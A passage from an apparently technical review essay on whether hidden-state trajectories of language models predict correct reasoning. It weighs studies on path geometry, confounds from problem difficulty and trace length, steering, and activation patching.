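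Correct and incorrect solutions moved almost the same distance early on, but correct solutions moved 6% and 13% farther in the last two stages. The early similarity is unsurprising because that distance starts at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning.

Classifiers trained on the late states and movements predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.83 across layers and a peak of 0.87. Classifiers trained on the early steps averaged about 0.63, slightly below the 0.65 of a classifier that used only the number of steps. The late AUROC was still 0.85 when the researchers balanced the solutions by length, so length doesn't explain the late result. Some improvement from early to late is expected, because an error the model hasn't made yet can't have affected its hidden states.

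In Sun and colleagues' results, averaged over three random seeds, the hidden state just before the answer marker predicted correctness about as well by itself (AUROC 0.859) as the features that included the last movement (0.853). This gives little support to their suggestion that correctness depends on how the model reaches its final state as well as on where that state is. Just before the answer marker, the model has finished its reasoning and has often written the result, so predicting correctness there is closer to checking a finished solution than to forecasting whether one will succeed.

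The signal also transferred poorly. The score of a predictor trained on GSM8K fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on MATH-500 and 0.64 on MMLU. It fell further, to 0.60, on GSM8K solutions without the required format. These problems came from the same benchmark as the training data, so the predictor must depend heavily on how the model lays out its solution.

### Steering a solution back to the average path

Steering means changing a model's hidden states while it writes. Sun and colleagues averaged the hidden states of correct training solutions at each step and called the result the ideal trajectory. When a new solution moved too far from this trajectory, at one step or in total, they pushed its hidden state back towards the average.

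Steering raised accuracy from 75.4% to 83.0% on GSM8K problems that the model originally answered in six steps, and from 67.7% to 75.4% on those it answered in seven. Accuracy hardly changed on problems with five steps or fewer, which make up most of the benchmark. The percentages are consistent with 13 more correct answers among 171 six-step problems and 5 more among 65 seven-step problems, so the seven-step gain could be due to chance.

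The experiment shows that shifting hidden states slightly toward the ideal trajectory can help on longer problems without making many correct solutions incorrect. But it doesn't include equally strong shifts in random directions, so it's unclear whether the ideal trajectory itself caused the improvement. Swapping hidden states between runs would test their effect more directly.

They also used the correctness predictor to decide when to add text before the final answer. Adding "Wait, let me double check" to every solution lowered accuracy by 30.5 points, compared with 0.7 points when it was added only to solutions predicted to fail. Adding another "Step" marker to those solutions instead raised accuracy by 0.9 points: it corrected 26 wrong solutions but made 14 right ones wrong. Only 90 of the roughly 160 solutions flagged by the predictor were actually wrong, so a predictor with a high AUROC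 can still produce many false alarms.

Steering can also change a solution's length. Pushing the hidden states towards those found just before the final answer made solutions shorter, and pushing them away made solutions longer. Moderate pushes changed accuracy by only about 1 point, but strong ones could make the model repeat itself.

### A signal in the first fifth of the response

Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, report a much stronger early signal than Sun and colleagues did. They tested three Qwen2.5 models on 86 MATH500 questions, with three attempts at each, and recorded the hidden state at every token in one layer about three-quarters of the way up the network. A classifier using the first 20% of the response predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.88 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 0.77 for the 1.5-billion one and 0.88 for the 7-billion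 one. Because the 20% point can't be located until a response is finished, they also tested the first 64 tokens, which gave AUROCs of 0.88, 0.80 and 0.84, respectively.

Much of this signal may come from the kind of question rather than the path's shape. Of the 77 numbers the classifier used, 45 describe the first, last and average positions of the hidden states, which can identify the kind of question. Half the questions came from the easiest level of the benchmark and half from the hardest, and knowing only a question's level would give AUROCs of about 0.78, 0.84 and 0.80.

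### Stalling and curved paths

In *Beyond Scalars*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) link failure to paths that turn sharply and make little progress. They tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on six benchmarks, including mathematics, science and social questions. They measured displacement per token and average curvature in the final layer. A classifier using these two measures had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.87.

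They also found that displacement grew roughly as T^0.82 in correct traces and T^0.53 in incorrect ones, where T is the number of tokens. A straight path at constant speed would give an exponent of 1, and a random walk would give 0.5. They interpret the difference as steady progress in correct traces and "hesitation loops" in incorrect ones.

Their measure of progress penalises long traces because it divides displacement by T. If displacement grows as T^0.53, a trace ten times as long scores only about a third as high. The two measures also overlap. Doubling the length of every step would halve the curvature, although the researchers describe their formula as independent of scale, so high curvature could partly reflect small steps.

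Before measuring the paths, the method uses correct and incorrect examples to choose eight directions in which the two groups move most differently. It is therefore partly a trained classifier rather than a neutral description of the path. On MATH, it scored 0.749 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, while an ordinary linear probe on the hidden states scored 0.747.

In *Tracing the Traces*, Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern without using labelled examples to choose directions. They tested three reasoning models of about 14 billion parameters on science questions, AIME problems and route-planning puzzles. They divided each trace into 500-token blocks, averaged the hidden states within each block, and averaged their measures of the path over all layers. Correct traces had a larger displacement per block, a shorter total path and steps better aligned with the overall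 direction. The average AUROCs for these three measures were 0.71, 0.74 and 0.73, respectively.

These measures also depend on trace length. A trace with more blocks usually has a longer total path, and a trace with only two blocks always has perfect alignment because its single step is the whole displacement.

### No clear difference in vector reasoning

In *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025) found no useful difference in shape between the paths of correct and incorrect solutions. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with the COCONUT method to solve GSM8K problems using six vectors instead of written reasoning. To get different attempts at the same problem, they randomly switched off parts of the network while it produced the vectors.

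Correct and incorrect paths had almost the same straightness (0.22 and 0.21) and total turning angle (9.32 and 9.38 radians). Correct paths were slightly more spread out, by 0.17 standard deviations, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.55. Larger differences appeared only in a subset where a trained classifier had judged every vector correctly, so these paths had been selected for being easy to classify.

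Six unrelated points in a high-dimensional space would also give a straightness of about 0.2. The distances between them are all about equal, so the displacement from the first point to the last is about one-fifth of the total length of the five steps. These paths therefore show no sign of steady movement towards an answer, whether the answer is right or wrong.

The vectors still matter for the answer, and their content can evidently be informative even when the shape of the path isn't. Replacing them entirely with noise reduced the chance of at least one correct answer in five attempts from 39% to 13%. Another classifier recognised 76% of correct solutions and rejected 73% of wrong ones, though it was built on the full model and could also use the question.

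### Which results can be reconciled?

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured how far hidden states moved from one token to the next in reasoning and non-reasoning models. In most of the reasoning models, hidden states moved farther on average in correct mathematical solutions than in wrong ones. A more detailed analysis of Qwen3-0.6B found that this difference was greatest near the end of the solution and in the higher layers. In the two non-reasoning models, hidden states moved less in correct solutions than in wrong ones. The number of tokens in a solution often predicted correctness about as well as hidden-state movement did.

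| Study | Models | What counts as one step | Layer | Correct solutions have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | A written step | Final | Larger late movements |
| Masoomi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, three sizes | One token | One, at 75% depth | A different mix of positions and movements |
| Jiang and colleagues | Four models, 4–8B | One token | Final | More displacement per token, less curvature |
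| Vilas and colleagues | Three reasoning models, about 14B | 500 tokens, averaged | All | More displacement per block, a shorter total path |
| Furuya and Tanimura | Five reasoning models, two others | One token | All | Larger movements in most reasoning models, smaller in the others |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 with COCONUT | One reasoning vector | Final | Almost the same path shape |

Correct traces can take larger steps on average and still have the shorter total paths that Vilas and colleagues found, because they can have fewer steps. For example, a correct trace with 1,000 steps of average length 1.1 would have a total path of 1,100, while a wrong trace with 2,000 steps of average length 1.0 would have a total path of 2,000.

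For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on GSM8K, Furuya and Tanimura found that correct solutions usually had smaller hidden-state movements than wrong ones, while Sun and colleagues found that correct solutions had larger movements. Both can be true because the two studies measured different movements. Furuya and Tanimura averaged every change from one token to the next across all layers, and this average had an AUROC of 0.39 for identifying correct solutions. Sun and colleagues found a difference only in the last two movements between step markers in the final layer. Small movements between tokens can add up to a large movement between step markers.

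The disagreement about early prediction probably comes partly from the choice of problems. The easiest and hardest MATH questions differ much more in difficulty than typical GSM8K problems do, so early hidden states can be more predictive of whether a solution will be correct. The studies also used different models and features, and nobody has yet run both methods on the same solutions.

The null result for COCONUT counts against the idea that every kind of successful reasoning follows a straighter path. It doesn't contradict the findings on written reasoning, since six vectors in a small model are very different from a trace of thousands of tokens.

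Studies agree to some extent that hidden states spread out less in failed attempts. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) examined multi-turn tasks, including mathematics and coding, and recorded one hidden state per turn. In all six comparisons, the hidden states spread out more over time in correct attempts than in incorrect ones. Failed attempts tend to be longer, and length by itself makes a path more curved and more spread out, so the paper compared attempts at the same turn.

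Jiang and colleagues' claim that displacement and curvature are a universal sign of good reasoning is harder to reconcile with the other results. The direction of the difference in token movements between correct and incorrect solutions depends on the model, and path shape is almost uninformative for COCONUT. Jiang and colleagues' method also lost accuracy on a new kind of task, although shifting the measurements to match the new task's averages recovered much of the loss. The evidence indicates that correct and incorrect paths differ in particular settings, but not that a single shape marks successful solutions.

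## Do hidden-state signals track the attempt or only the difficulty of the problem?

A model's hidden states depend on the problem as well as on the solution so far, so a probe that separates right from wrong solutions may only be detecting how hard the problem is. Anyone deciding whether to stop a failing attempt and start another needs a signal about the attempt itself, because a new attempt would face the same difficulty.

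### Twenty attempts at two problems

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of two problems. It solves the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A score gives 1 to every attempt at the easy problem and 0 to every attempt at the hard one, regardless of what the model wrote. We compute the score's AUROC by comparing each of the ten correct attempts with each of the ten wrong ones.

| Correct attempt at | Wrong attempt at | Pairs | Result |
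|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 81 | Right order |
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 | Tie |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 9 | Tie |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 1 | Wrong order |

Ties count as half, so the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within either problem, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

Bulut gives the general rule:

AUROC_pooled = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between.

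Here λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. In the example, λ is 0.18 and the AUROC between problems is 81/82, or 0.99. With 50 easy and 50 hard problems instead of one of each, λ falls to 0.0036, so pairs from the same problem barely affect the pooled figure. With one attempt per problem, as in Sun and colleagues' test of their correctness predictor, λ is zero.

The AUROC can be high even when the problems differ less than in the example. If success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, scoring each problem by its success rate gives an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. Many published probes have about the same AUROC.

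### How well difficulty predicts success

To test how well difficulty alone predicts success on real data, Bulut used 192,315 public solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems. Bulut scored each solution by the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem, though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. This score had an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut gives for published probes of hidden states. When there is only one other attempt, an AUROC of 0.873 means that the other attempt succeeded about 75 percentage points more often when the scored solution was right than when it was wrong.

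The result isn't limited to mathematics. On 64 graduate-level science questions with 256 attempts each by Llama-3.3-70B, the same kind of score reached 0.917.

A score built this way can't be used to rank attempts at the same problem. For a correct attempt at the easy problem above, eight of the other nine attempts succeeded, while for the wrong attempt, all nine did. The score always ranks the wrong attempt higher, so its AUROC within a problem is 0. These comparisons show that difficulty could produce the published figures, but not that any particular probe tracks difficulty, because a probe has no access to the results of other attempts.

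### A test fixed in advance

Bulut also tested whether the first 512 tokens of a trace help predict success once the problem is taken into account. The traces came from the same two small models as the restart experiment. A baseline predictor used only information available before the first token: the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, five simple counts from its text, and which model was answering. A second predictor added fifteen measurements of the early trace, including token entropy and how far the hidden state moved. Bulut fixed the method and the criterion for success before looking at the test problems.

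The baseline had an AUROC of 0.83 and the second predictor 0.85. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to +0.17, so the test detected no gain but doesn't rule out a fairly large one. Measuring the early signals after 128, 256, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens didn't produce a detectable gain either.

The test was too small to settle much. It had 33 traces, and on the 16 from Gemma-4 E4B the baseline already ranked every pair correctly, so the early signals could not improve it. On the 17 from Ministral-3 3B, adding the early signals raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.76. Removing the official difficulty level from the baseline raised its overall AUROC from 0.83 to 0.91 when it should have lowered it, which gives an idea of how much chance affects these numbers.

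### The same probe within problems

A larger analysis by Bulut gives much stronger evidence. Joey David had reported that a probe could predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens, using one trace per problem. Bulut reconstructed this probe on a public collection of solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. Twenty-two of the problems had enough successes and failures to compare attempts at the same problem.

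| Tokens written | AUROC, problems pooled | AUROC within problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

The pooled result matched David's, but among attempts at the same problem, the probe did no better than chance at any of the ten positions Bulut tested. The pooled AUROC also fell quickly as the model wrote more. Bulut attributes this to some information about the prompt, which is still present in the hidden states of the first few tokens but fades as the solution goes on.

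The result at four tokens is partly unavoidable, because two attempts that begin with the same four tokens have identical hidden states at that point and no probe can tell them apart. Later positions are more informative because the texts have had more tokens in which to diverge.

Even a perfect probe could do badly early in a trace if the outcome is still uncertain. Suppose the success probability starts at 50% and the first tokens move it to either 55% or 45%, with equal chances. A score equal to this probability has a within-problem AUROC of only 0.55. An AUROC near 0.5 can therefore mean either that the probe misses information about the outcome or that there is hardly any to find. Rollouts from the same prefixes would distinguish these cases.

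The probe might also have missed information about the attempt because Bulut trained it on all problems together, where difficulty is the easiest thing to learn. To check this, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained a new probe on what remained. Its AUROC within problems was 0.49 after four tokens, 0.56 after 32, and between 0.52 and 0.54 at later positions.

Separate probes for each problem found a strong early signal in three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. In two of these, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model sometimes skipped its reasoning and answered at once. The three problems contained only 84 of the 2,178 failures. The probes could therefore detect some failures almost from the first token, but not the common ones on hard problems. These results come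 from linear probes on one 7-billion-parameter model, on mathematics, and in the first 512 tokens.

### What remains after correcting for length

Difficulty also affects the shape of a hidden-state path by changing its length, because models write more on harder problems and longer paths are less direct. Gjølbye and colleagues measured this on 500 problems each from competitive programming, MATH and Boolean satisfiability, where the model must decide whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families.

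They estimated difficulty on a continuous scale from the results of 32 models, assuming that model j solves problem i with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θⱼ − bᵢ)), where θⱼ is the model's ability and bᵢ the problem's difficulty. They then fitted a line that predicts directness from the logarithm of the solution's length, and subtracted the predicted directness from the actual directness to get the part that length doesn't explain. The table gives the median rank correlation of this part with difficulty.

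| Domain | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| MATH | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Before the correction, the median for reasoning models on programming problems was −0.73. Harder programming problems therefore had more direct paths than their length would suggest, but only in reasoning models. On satisfiability problems, the link between difficulty and directness appeared in both groups of models, so it can't come from reasoning training. The link almost disappeared on MATH, the source of most of the evidence about correct and incorrect paths.

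Another measure is the number of directions needed to capture 90% of the variation in a path's hidden states. For reasoning models, its correlation with difficulty also fell, from 0.65 to 0.18 on programming and from 0.58 to zero on satisfiability. The variability of curvature still correlated clearly with difficulty on programming (−0.52) but only weakly elsewhere.

Even the programming result depends on how one corrects for length. Gjølbye and colleagues tried four methods. Fitting directness to 1/√N, where N is the number of tokens, ranked the models almost exactly as the main method did. Fitting the logarithm of directness gave an unrelated order, and comparing solutions of similar length tended to reverse the order. They regard the variability of curvature as more stable, but its median for reasoning models on programming ranged from about −0.5 to −0.02 across the four methods. Reasoning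 models had higher directness than ordinary ones under all four, so the evidence for a difference between the groups is stronger than the evidence for its size.

These correlations are all with difficulty, not success. For one reasoning model with 30 attempts per programming problem, differences between problems accounted for about 80% of the variance in directness. Only the remaining 20% could help distinguish good from bad attempts at the same problem. The correlation with difficulty was already present in the first tenth of the programming solutions, as one would expect if it reflects the problem more than the progress of the attempt.

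Gjølbye and colleagues also removed from the hidden states everything a linear probe could use to predict difficulty, and the correlation between directness and difficulty didn't change. They take this to mean that the two signals are independent. But for programming, the removal took only three rounds, each probably deleting one of 3,584 dimensions, which would hardly change distances along the path.

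### Locating the step where a solution is lost

A probe can locate the step where a solution goes wrong only if it uses information about the attempt. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote 144,000 traces on hard mathematics problems. The researchers divided the traces into steps of at least 400 tokens and sampled 8 or 16 rollouts from about 60% of the steps in each wrong trace.

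They call a prefix recoverable if the success rate is above 10% there or at any later point they measured in the same trace. This gives three kinds of failure:

- In a capability gap, the trace is unrecoverable from the start. These made up 56% of failures for the 4B model and 53% for the 8B model.
- In a near miss, the trace is still recoverable at the last measured point but ends in a wrong answer (5% and 9%).
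- The remaining traces, 39% and 38%, become unrecoverable at some step along the way. This is the step the probes had to find.

The rollouts could use at most 4,096 tokens, while the original traces could use about 16,000. As in Bulut's restart experiment, some problems may therefore look unsolvable only because the solution didn't fit within the token limit.

Solutions that became unrecoverable typically did so 70% to 75% of the way through, so a rule that always guesses the same fraction of the trace can do quite well. A guess counted as a hit if it was within two steps of the correct step, a window of at least 2,000 tokens. On 2,289 traces from the 4B model, the rule scored 46.9%. Probes trained to find the step averaged 46.3% with the better of two training settings, and none of the ten probes beat the rule. For the 8B model, a probe trained on rollout success rates scored 42.9%, compared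 with 50.3% for the rule.

In about a third of the traces, only the probe or only the rule found the step, so the probes weren't simply copying the rule. The average of the five probes from the better training setting beat the rule by 2.6 points (interval 0.2 to 5.0), but the average from the other setting showed no clear gain. The hidden states therefore seem to contain a little information about the step beyond the length of the trace.

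Noise in the labels and hidden-state readings may hide more of the signal. Subhnil and colleagues labelled some traces a second time with fewer rollouts. Of the traces that the second labelling classed as lost partway, about 10% had been classed as a different kind of failure in the first. Their software also read many hidden states too early, and for about half of the traces, the state recorded for the final step came from an earlier step.

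Predicting whether the final answer was right went better, with a probe reaching an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, reached 0.78 and 0.77. After the researchers removed the effects of length, official difficulty and three other variables, the probe's AUROC was still 0.73 and 0.72. Some of the remaining signal may still reflect difficulty, because an official rating only roughly predicts how often a particular model succeeds. Nearly every problem had four traces, so the same data could be used to compare attempts at the same problem.

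A probe's scores also depend on how it was trained. For the 8B model, the probe trained on final answers scored a trace lost partway above a near miss 76% of the time. A probe trained on rollout success rates did so only 40% of the time from the same hidden states. The probes also differed in other ways, so the training labels may not be the only cause.

### Still solvable, or going to be solved?

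Rollouts give noisy labels, but in some tasks a program can determine exactly whether a solution is still possible. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, built such a task, ChainSearch, from the Countdown number puzzle. The model gets six numbers and must combine some of them to reach a target. After each operation it writes down the remaining numbers, and it can write BACK to return to an earlier set.

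A smaller example uses the numbers 2, 3 and 10 and a target of 50. Adding 2 and 3 leaves 5 and 10, which multiply to 50. Multiplying 2 and 3 instead leaves 6 and 10, and no operation on those gives 50, so the model can solve the problem from that state only by going back.

This gives separate labels for whether the target can still be reached from the current numbers and whether the model's final answer will be right. Studies of mathematics usually have to combine these labels. They can differ because a model can fail from a solvable state or recover from a dead end by going back.

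Nwadike and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch, and it solved 71% of the puzzles. Probes could predict the final answer better than chance early in the trace, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. The hidden-state directions for the two labels were related but different, with a cosine similarity of around 0.5 in the attention heads, where they agreed best. Some agreement is expected because solvable states lead to right answers more often.

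The final-answer result has the same weakness as the early probes. The data appear to contain one trace per puzzle, so differences in difficulty between puzzles could account for much of the AUROC. The AUROC's rise along the trace is better evidence of a signal about the attempt, because the puzzle's difficulty doesn't change. But near the end the model has already written whether it reached the target, and a probe could detect that. The label for solvable states is more useful because it can change several times within one trace, so a probe could be tested on states from the same attempt.

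The labels are only as accurate as the program that computes them. Nwadike and colleagues give an example of a dead end in which the numbers 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 remain and the target is 425, but this target can be reached, since 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) = 425. The error may be only in the example and not in the data.

### Minimum controls for claims about a trajectory

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, make a claim that needs these controls. They run a probe at every token and use the shape of the resulting curve to predict harmful responses and wrong mathematical answers. Where a single reading from the probe predicted poorly, using the curve raised AUROC by an average of 21.7 points. The curve covers the prompt as well as the reasoning, so attributing the gain to the reasoning would require comparing the full curve with the prompt's part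 alone. The size of the gain also depends on how poorly the single reading did. In one case its AUROC was 30.7%, and reversing its predictions would have raised that to 69.3%.

A claim that hidden states reveal how an attempt is going needs at least the following:

- **Several attempts at each problem.** The main result should be the AUROC within problems, and no problem should appear in both the training and the test data. With only one attempt per problem, the signal has to improve on a predictor that sees the problem but none of the solution.
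- **A comparison with length.** A predictor that uses only the number of tokens or steps should be scored on the same traces. Geometric measures should be reported before and after correction, with more than one method of correction.
- **A comparison with the text.** If a classifier that reads the solution does as well, the hidden states add nothing for prediction.
- **A prediction point that exists in practice.** A prediction after 512 tokens can be used during an attempt, but one after 20% of the finished trace can't. If rollouts supply the labels, every prefix should also have the same total token limit.
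- **Enough problems.** Attempts at the same problem aren't independent, so error estimates have to resample whole problems. With ten attempts at each of 100 problems that the model solves about half the time, the average within-problem AUROC of a useless score has a standard error of about 0.02. That is enough to detect an AUROC of 0.55, and it takes only 1,000 traces.

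## Does changing the hidden states change the outcome?

A probe that passes all these controls shows that the hidden states contain information about the attempt, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden states during a run and check whether the answers change. The models in the experiments below are all open-weight and have at most 9 billion parameters.

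### Why a readable signal may not be a cause

A probe can predict success from anything in the hidden state that correlates with it, including features that don't affect the outcome. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state both tend to be high when a solution will succeed, but the later layers use only the first. A probe could predict the outcome from the second number, even though changing that number would not change the outcome.

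Even when the model uses the signal, the probe's weights can be a poor guide to changing that signal. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is s + n and the second is n, where s is higher in correct solutions and n is noise. The probe can recover s by subtracting the second number from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. On average, though, correct and incorrect solutions differ only in the first number. Pushing a state along the probe's weights would also change the second number, which is unrelated to success. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured this mismatch in 150 probes and found that the weights were typically about 75° away from the actual difference between the two groups of states.

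Removing what a probe detects may not help either. In one experiment, *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) replaced wrong intermediate values in the text. The share of cases in which the probe flagged an error fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy didn't rise in proportion.

### Activation patching and its controls

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another:

1. Run the model on one text, the source, and save the hidden state at a chosen token and layer.
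2. Start a second run, the target, such as another attempt at the same problem.
3. At the same layer of the target run, replace the hidden state at one token with the saved one.
4. Let the model compute the remaining layers and write the rest of its answer.
5. Repeat this for many runs and compare the outcomes with those of unpatched runs.

The patch can affect later tokens through the keys and values of the layers above it, or by changing the next token. A patch to the last layer's output has no layers above it, so it can affect later tokens only by changing the next token.

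Almost any disturbance can change an answer, so a patching experiment needs controls:

- A random state of the same size shows how often mere disturbance has the same effect.
- A state from another problem shows whether the effect depends on this problem or on something general, such as a switch to writing out steps.
- Plain resampling, with no patch, shows how often the outcome would have changed anyway.

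For example, suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time. Researchers patch 100 failed attempts near the beginning, and 45 of them then succeed. About 40 would have succeeded on a second try without the patch, so it probably added only about 5 successes.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) used the first two controls on 32 simple word problems with Qwen2.5-0.5B. The researchers patched the outputs of several attention heads from a step-by-step run into a run that answered immediately. This brought the probabilities for the first token of the answer closer to those of the step-by-step run, reducing the average distance from 0.39 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.69. Patches from another problem helped less, and random ones didn't reproduce the improvement. But the random control was at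 a disadvantage, because the researchers chose the best real states from a whole trace and tried only one random state per head.

### A signal that predicts errors but doesn't fix them

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a signal that predicts errors can also be used to correct them. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the last token of finished traces separated correct from incorrect MATH-500 solutions with an AUROC of 0.95. The model's stated confidence separated them much less well, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. The researchers then tried four ways to raise accuracy.

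| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering away from the error direction, best strength | 53% → 56% | 60% → 64% |
| Steering, greatest strength | 53% → 47% | 60% → 64% |
| Picking one of 12 attempts at random | 56% | 72% |
| Picking one of 12 attempts with the probe | 62% | 70% |
| Majority vote over 12 attempts | 75% | 75% |
| Asking the model to revise every answer | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
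| Patching in a state from a correct trace | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |
| Patching in a half-and-half blend | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal, because it reflects how well the computation is going but can't be used to redirect it. Subhnil and colleagues say more cautiously that steering did not consistently raise accuracy.

Only steering and patching change the hidden states, so only they test whether the signal affects the outcome. Picking among attempts at one problem tests whether the probe can tell right attempts from wrong ones, which it apparently can't do well. When Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem in four models, the differences in score corresponded to AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.69, assuming the scores were normally distributed. Asking for a revision tests whether the model can find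 its own mistakes, regardless of what its hidden states contain.

The steering test also has a weakness. It replaces the state h with

h′ = h − α(h·w)w,

where w is a vector of length one along the probe's weights. With α = 1, this removes the part of h that lies along w. With α = 8, it reverses that part and makes it seven times as large, so a state on the "correct" side of zero would move to the "error" side. The method also relies on probe weights, which can point far away from the real difference between correct and incorrect solutions.

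The patching test was small, with percentages that fit 23 trials for the 3B model and 15 for the 7B model. Subtracting the error direction in the same test raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which would be seven right answers instead of five. The test therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit. Yuan and colleagues also don't report patches with random states or states from other problems. The fall to 0% does show that hidden states affect the outcome, but the model never encounters a blend of two states in normal use, just as it never encounters the blocked sentences used in attention suppression.

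Other experiments support the narrower conclusion that moving hidden states along a direction that predicts correctness usually doesn't improve accuracy. Nwadike and colleagues tried three kinds of direction in their small puzzle model: probe weights, differences between average states, and vectors optimised to make the right final answer more likely. None consistently improved the model's reasoning.

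Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B. Probes could predict whether the model would ignore an error, correct it or follow it, but pushing the hidden states along a single direction didn't change this behaviour in 11,556 runs. Pushing along eight directions at once, at the greatest strength, changed the behaviour in about 25% of the cases where the model had followed the error. A signal spread over several directions may therefore be partly usable for changing behaviour even when no single direction is.

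### Right answers from failed traces

Patching worked much better when the target run contained no reasoning. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,319 GSM8K problems. Each model answered every problem twice, once step by step and once when told to give only the answer. They then patched the hidden state of a single token from the written reasoning into the end of the prompt in the direct-answer run, repeating this for every reasoning token at about half of the layers.

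Llama's accuracy was 84.6% with written reasoning and 8.7% without it. At least one patch produced the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including 205 of the 211 on which the written reasoning had failed.

Each problem had about 2,700 patches (about 170 tokens times 16 layers), so one success is weak evidence. If each patch had an independent 0.2% chance of working, 99.5% of problems would have at least one success. The average success rate is more convincing. In Llama's failed traces, 12.6% of patches worked, with a median of 8.1% per problem. The table gives success rates for different kinds of patch, with correct and failed traces combined.

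| Source of the patched state | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| People and things in the problem | 36.1% | 39.6% |
| Results of calculations | 19.2% | 11.9% |
| Numbers going into calculations | 13.2% | 11.5% |
| First quarter of the trace | 33.6% | 36.0% |
| Last quarter of the trace | 22.0% | 23.2% |
| Early layers | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Middle layers | 31.4% | 27.9% |
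| Late layers | 30.0% | 33.8% |

Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that a single state can encode enough information to solve the problem. But in many cases, the model worked through the problem again after the patch. In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas, and the model has to find the total. In the original trace, the model multiplied 200 by 0.145 and answered 229. After a patch from the word "find", it calculated 45% of 200, added the resulting 90 pears to 200 and reached the correct total of 490.

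When Llama wrote out full reasoning after a patch to its hidden states, 62.5% of its answers were right. When it gave only a number, 10.8% were right, close to its 8.7% without any patch. When the output could be long enough, patching from one fixed location early in the trace solved up to 80% of the problems, nearly as many as ordinary step-by-step reasoning did. Early states may therefore mainly get the model to start reasoning, which the prompt had told it not to do.

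The results for the last layer fit this explanation. Patching that layer worked best for Qwen, and a patch there can only change the first token of the answer. In one of Llama's examples, the trace gave the wrong profit for someone who renovates and sells a house. After a patch in the last layer, the answer began with the word "increases", and the model then reached the correct profit of $70,000. A useful control would insert that first word as ordinary text, without a patch.

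The researchers replaced about 65,000 successful patches with random vectors of the same size, and 20.7% still produced the right answer. The drop from 100% exaggerates the effect, because they tested only patches that had already worked, and only about a quarter of all patches did. But when the new vectors pointed roughly the same way as the originals, 82.5% still produced the right answer, so the direction of the state clearly matters.

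A later study by Mehrafarin and Konstas comes close to patching in states from other problems, which the earlier work didn't do. For each question in 25 tasks, they averaged the states that had produced the right answer when patched in and subtracted half the average of those that hadn't. They then turned the prompt's last hidden state toward the resulting direction. Without written reasoning, this raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85% and Qwen's from 52% to 86%. With written reasoning, the models scored 69% and 77%. A direction averaged over all the questions in a task gave only 46% and 50%.

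This isn't a fair comparison with written reasoning, because the researchers used the correct answers to build the directions. In 22 of the 25 tasks, the answer is a choice such as yes or no, or a letter, so the direction may just point to the right option. A result from the average of the unsuccessful states supports this suspicion. Turning Llama's state towards that average gave 7% accuracy on true-or-false questions about logical expressions, where guessing would give about 50%. If the unsuccessful states merely lacked useful information, accuracy should have been close to that of guessing.

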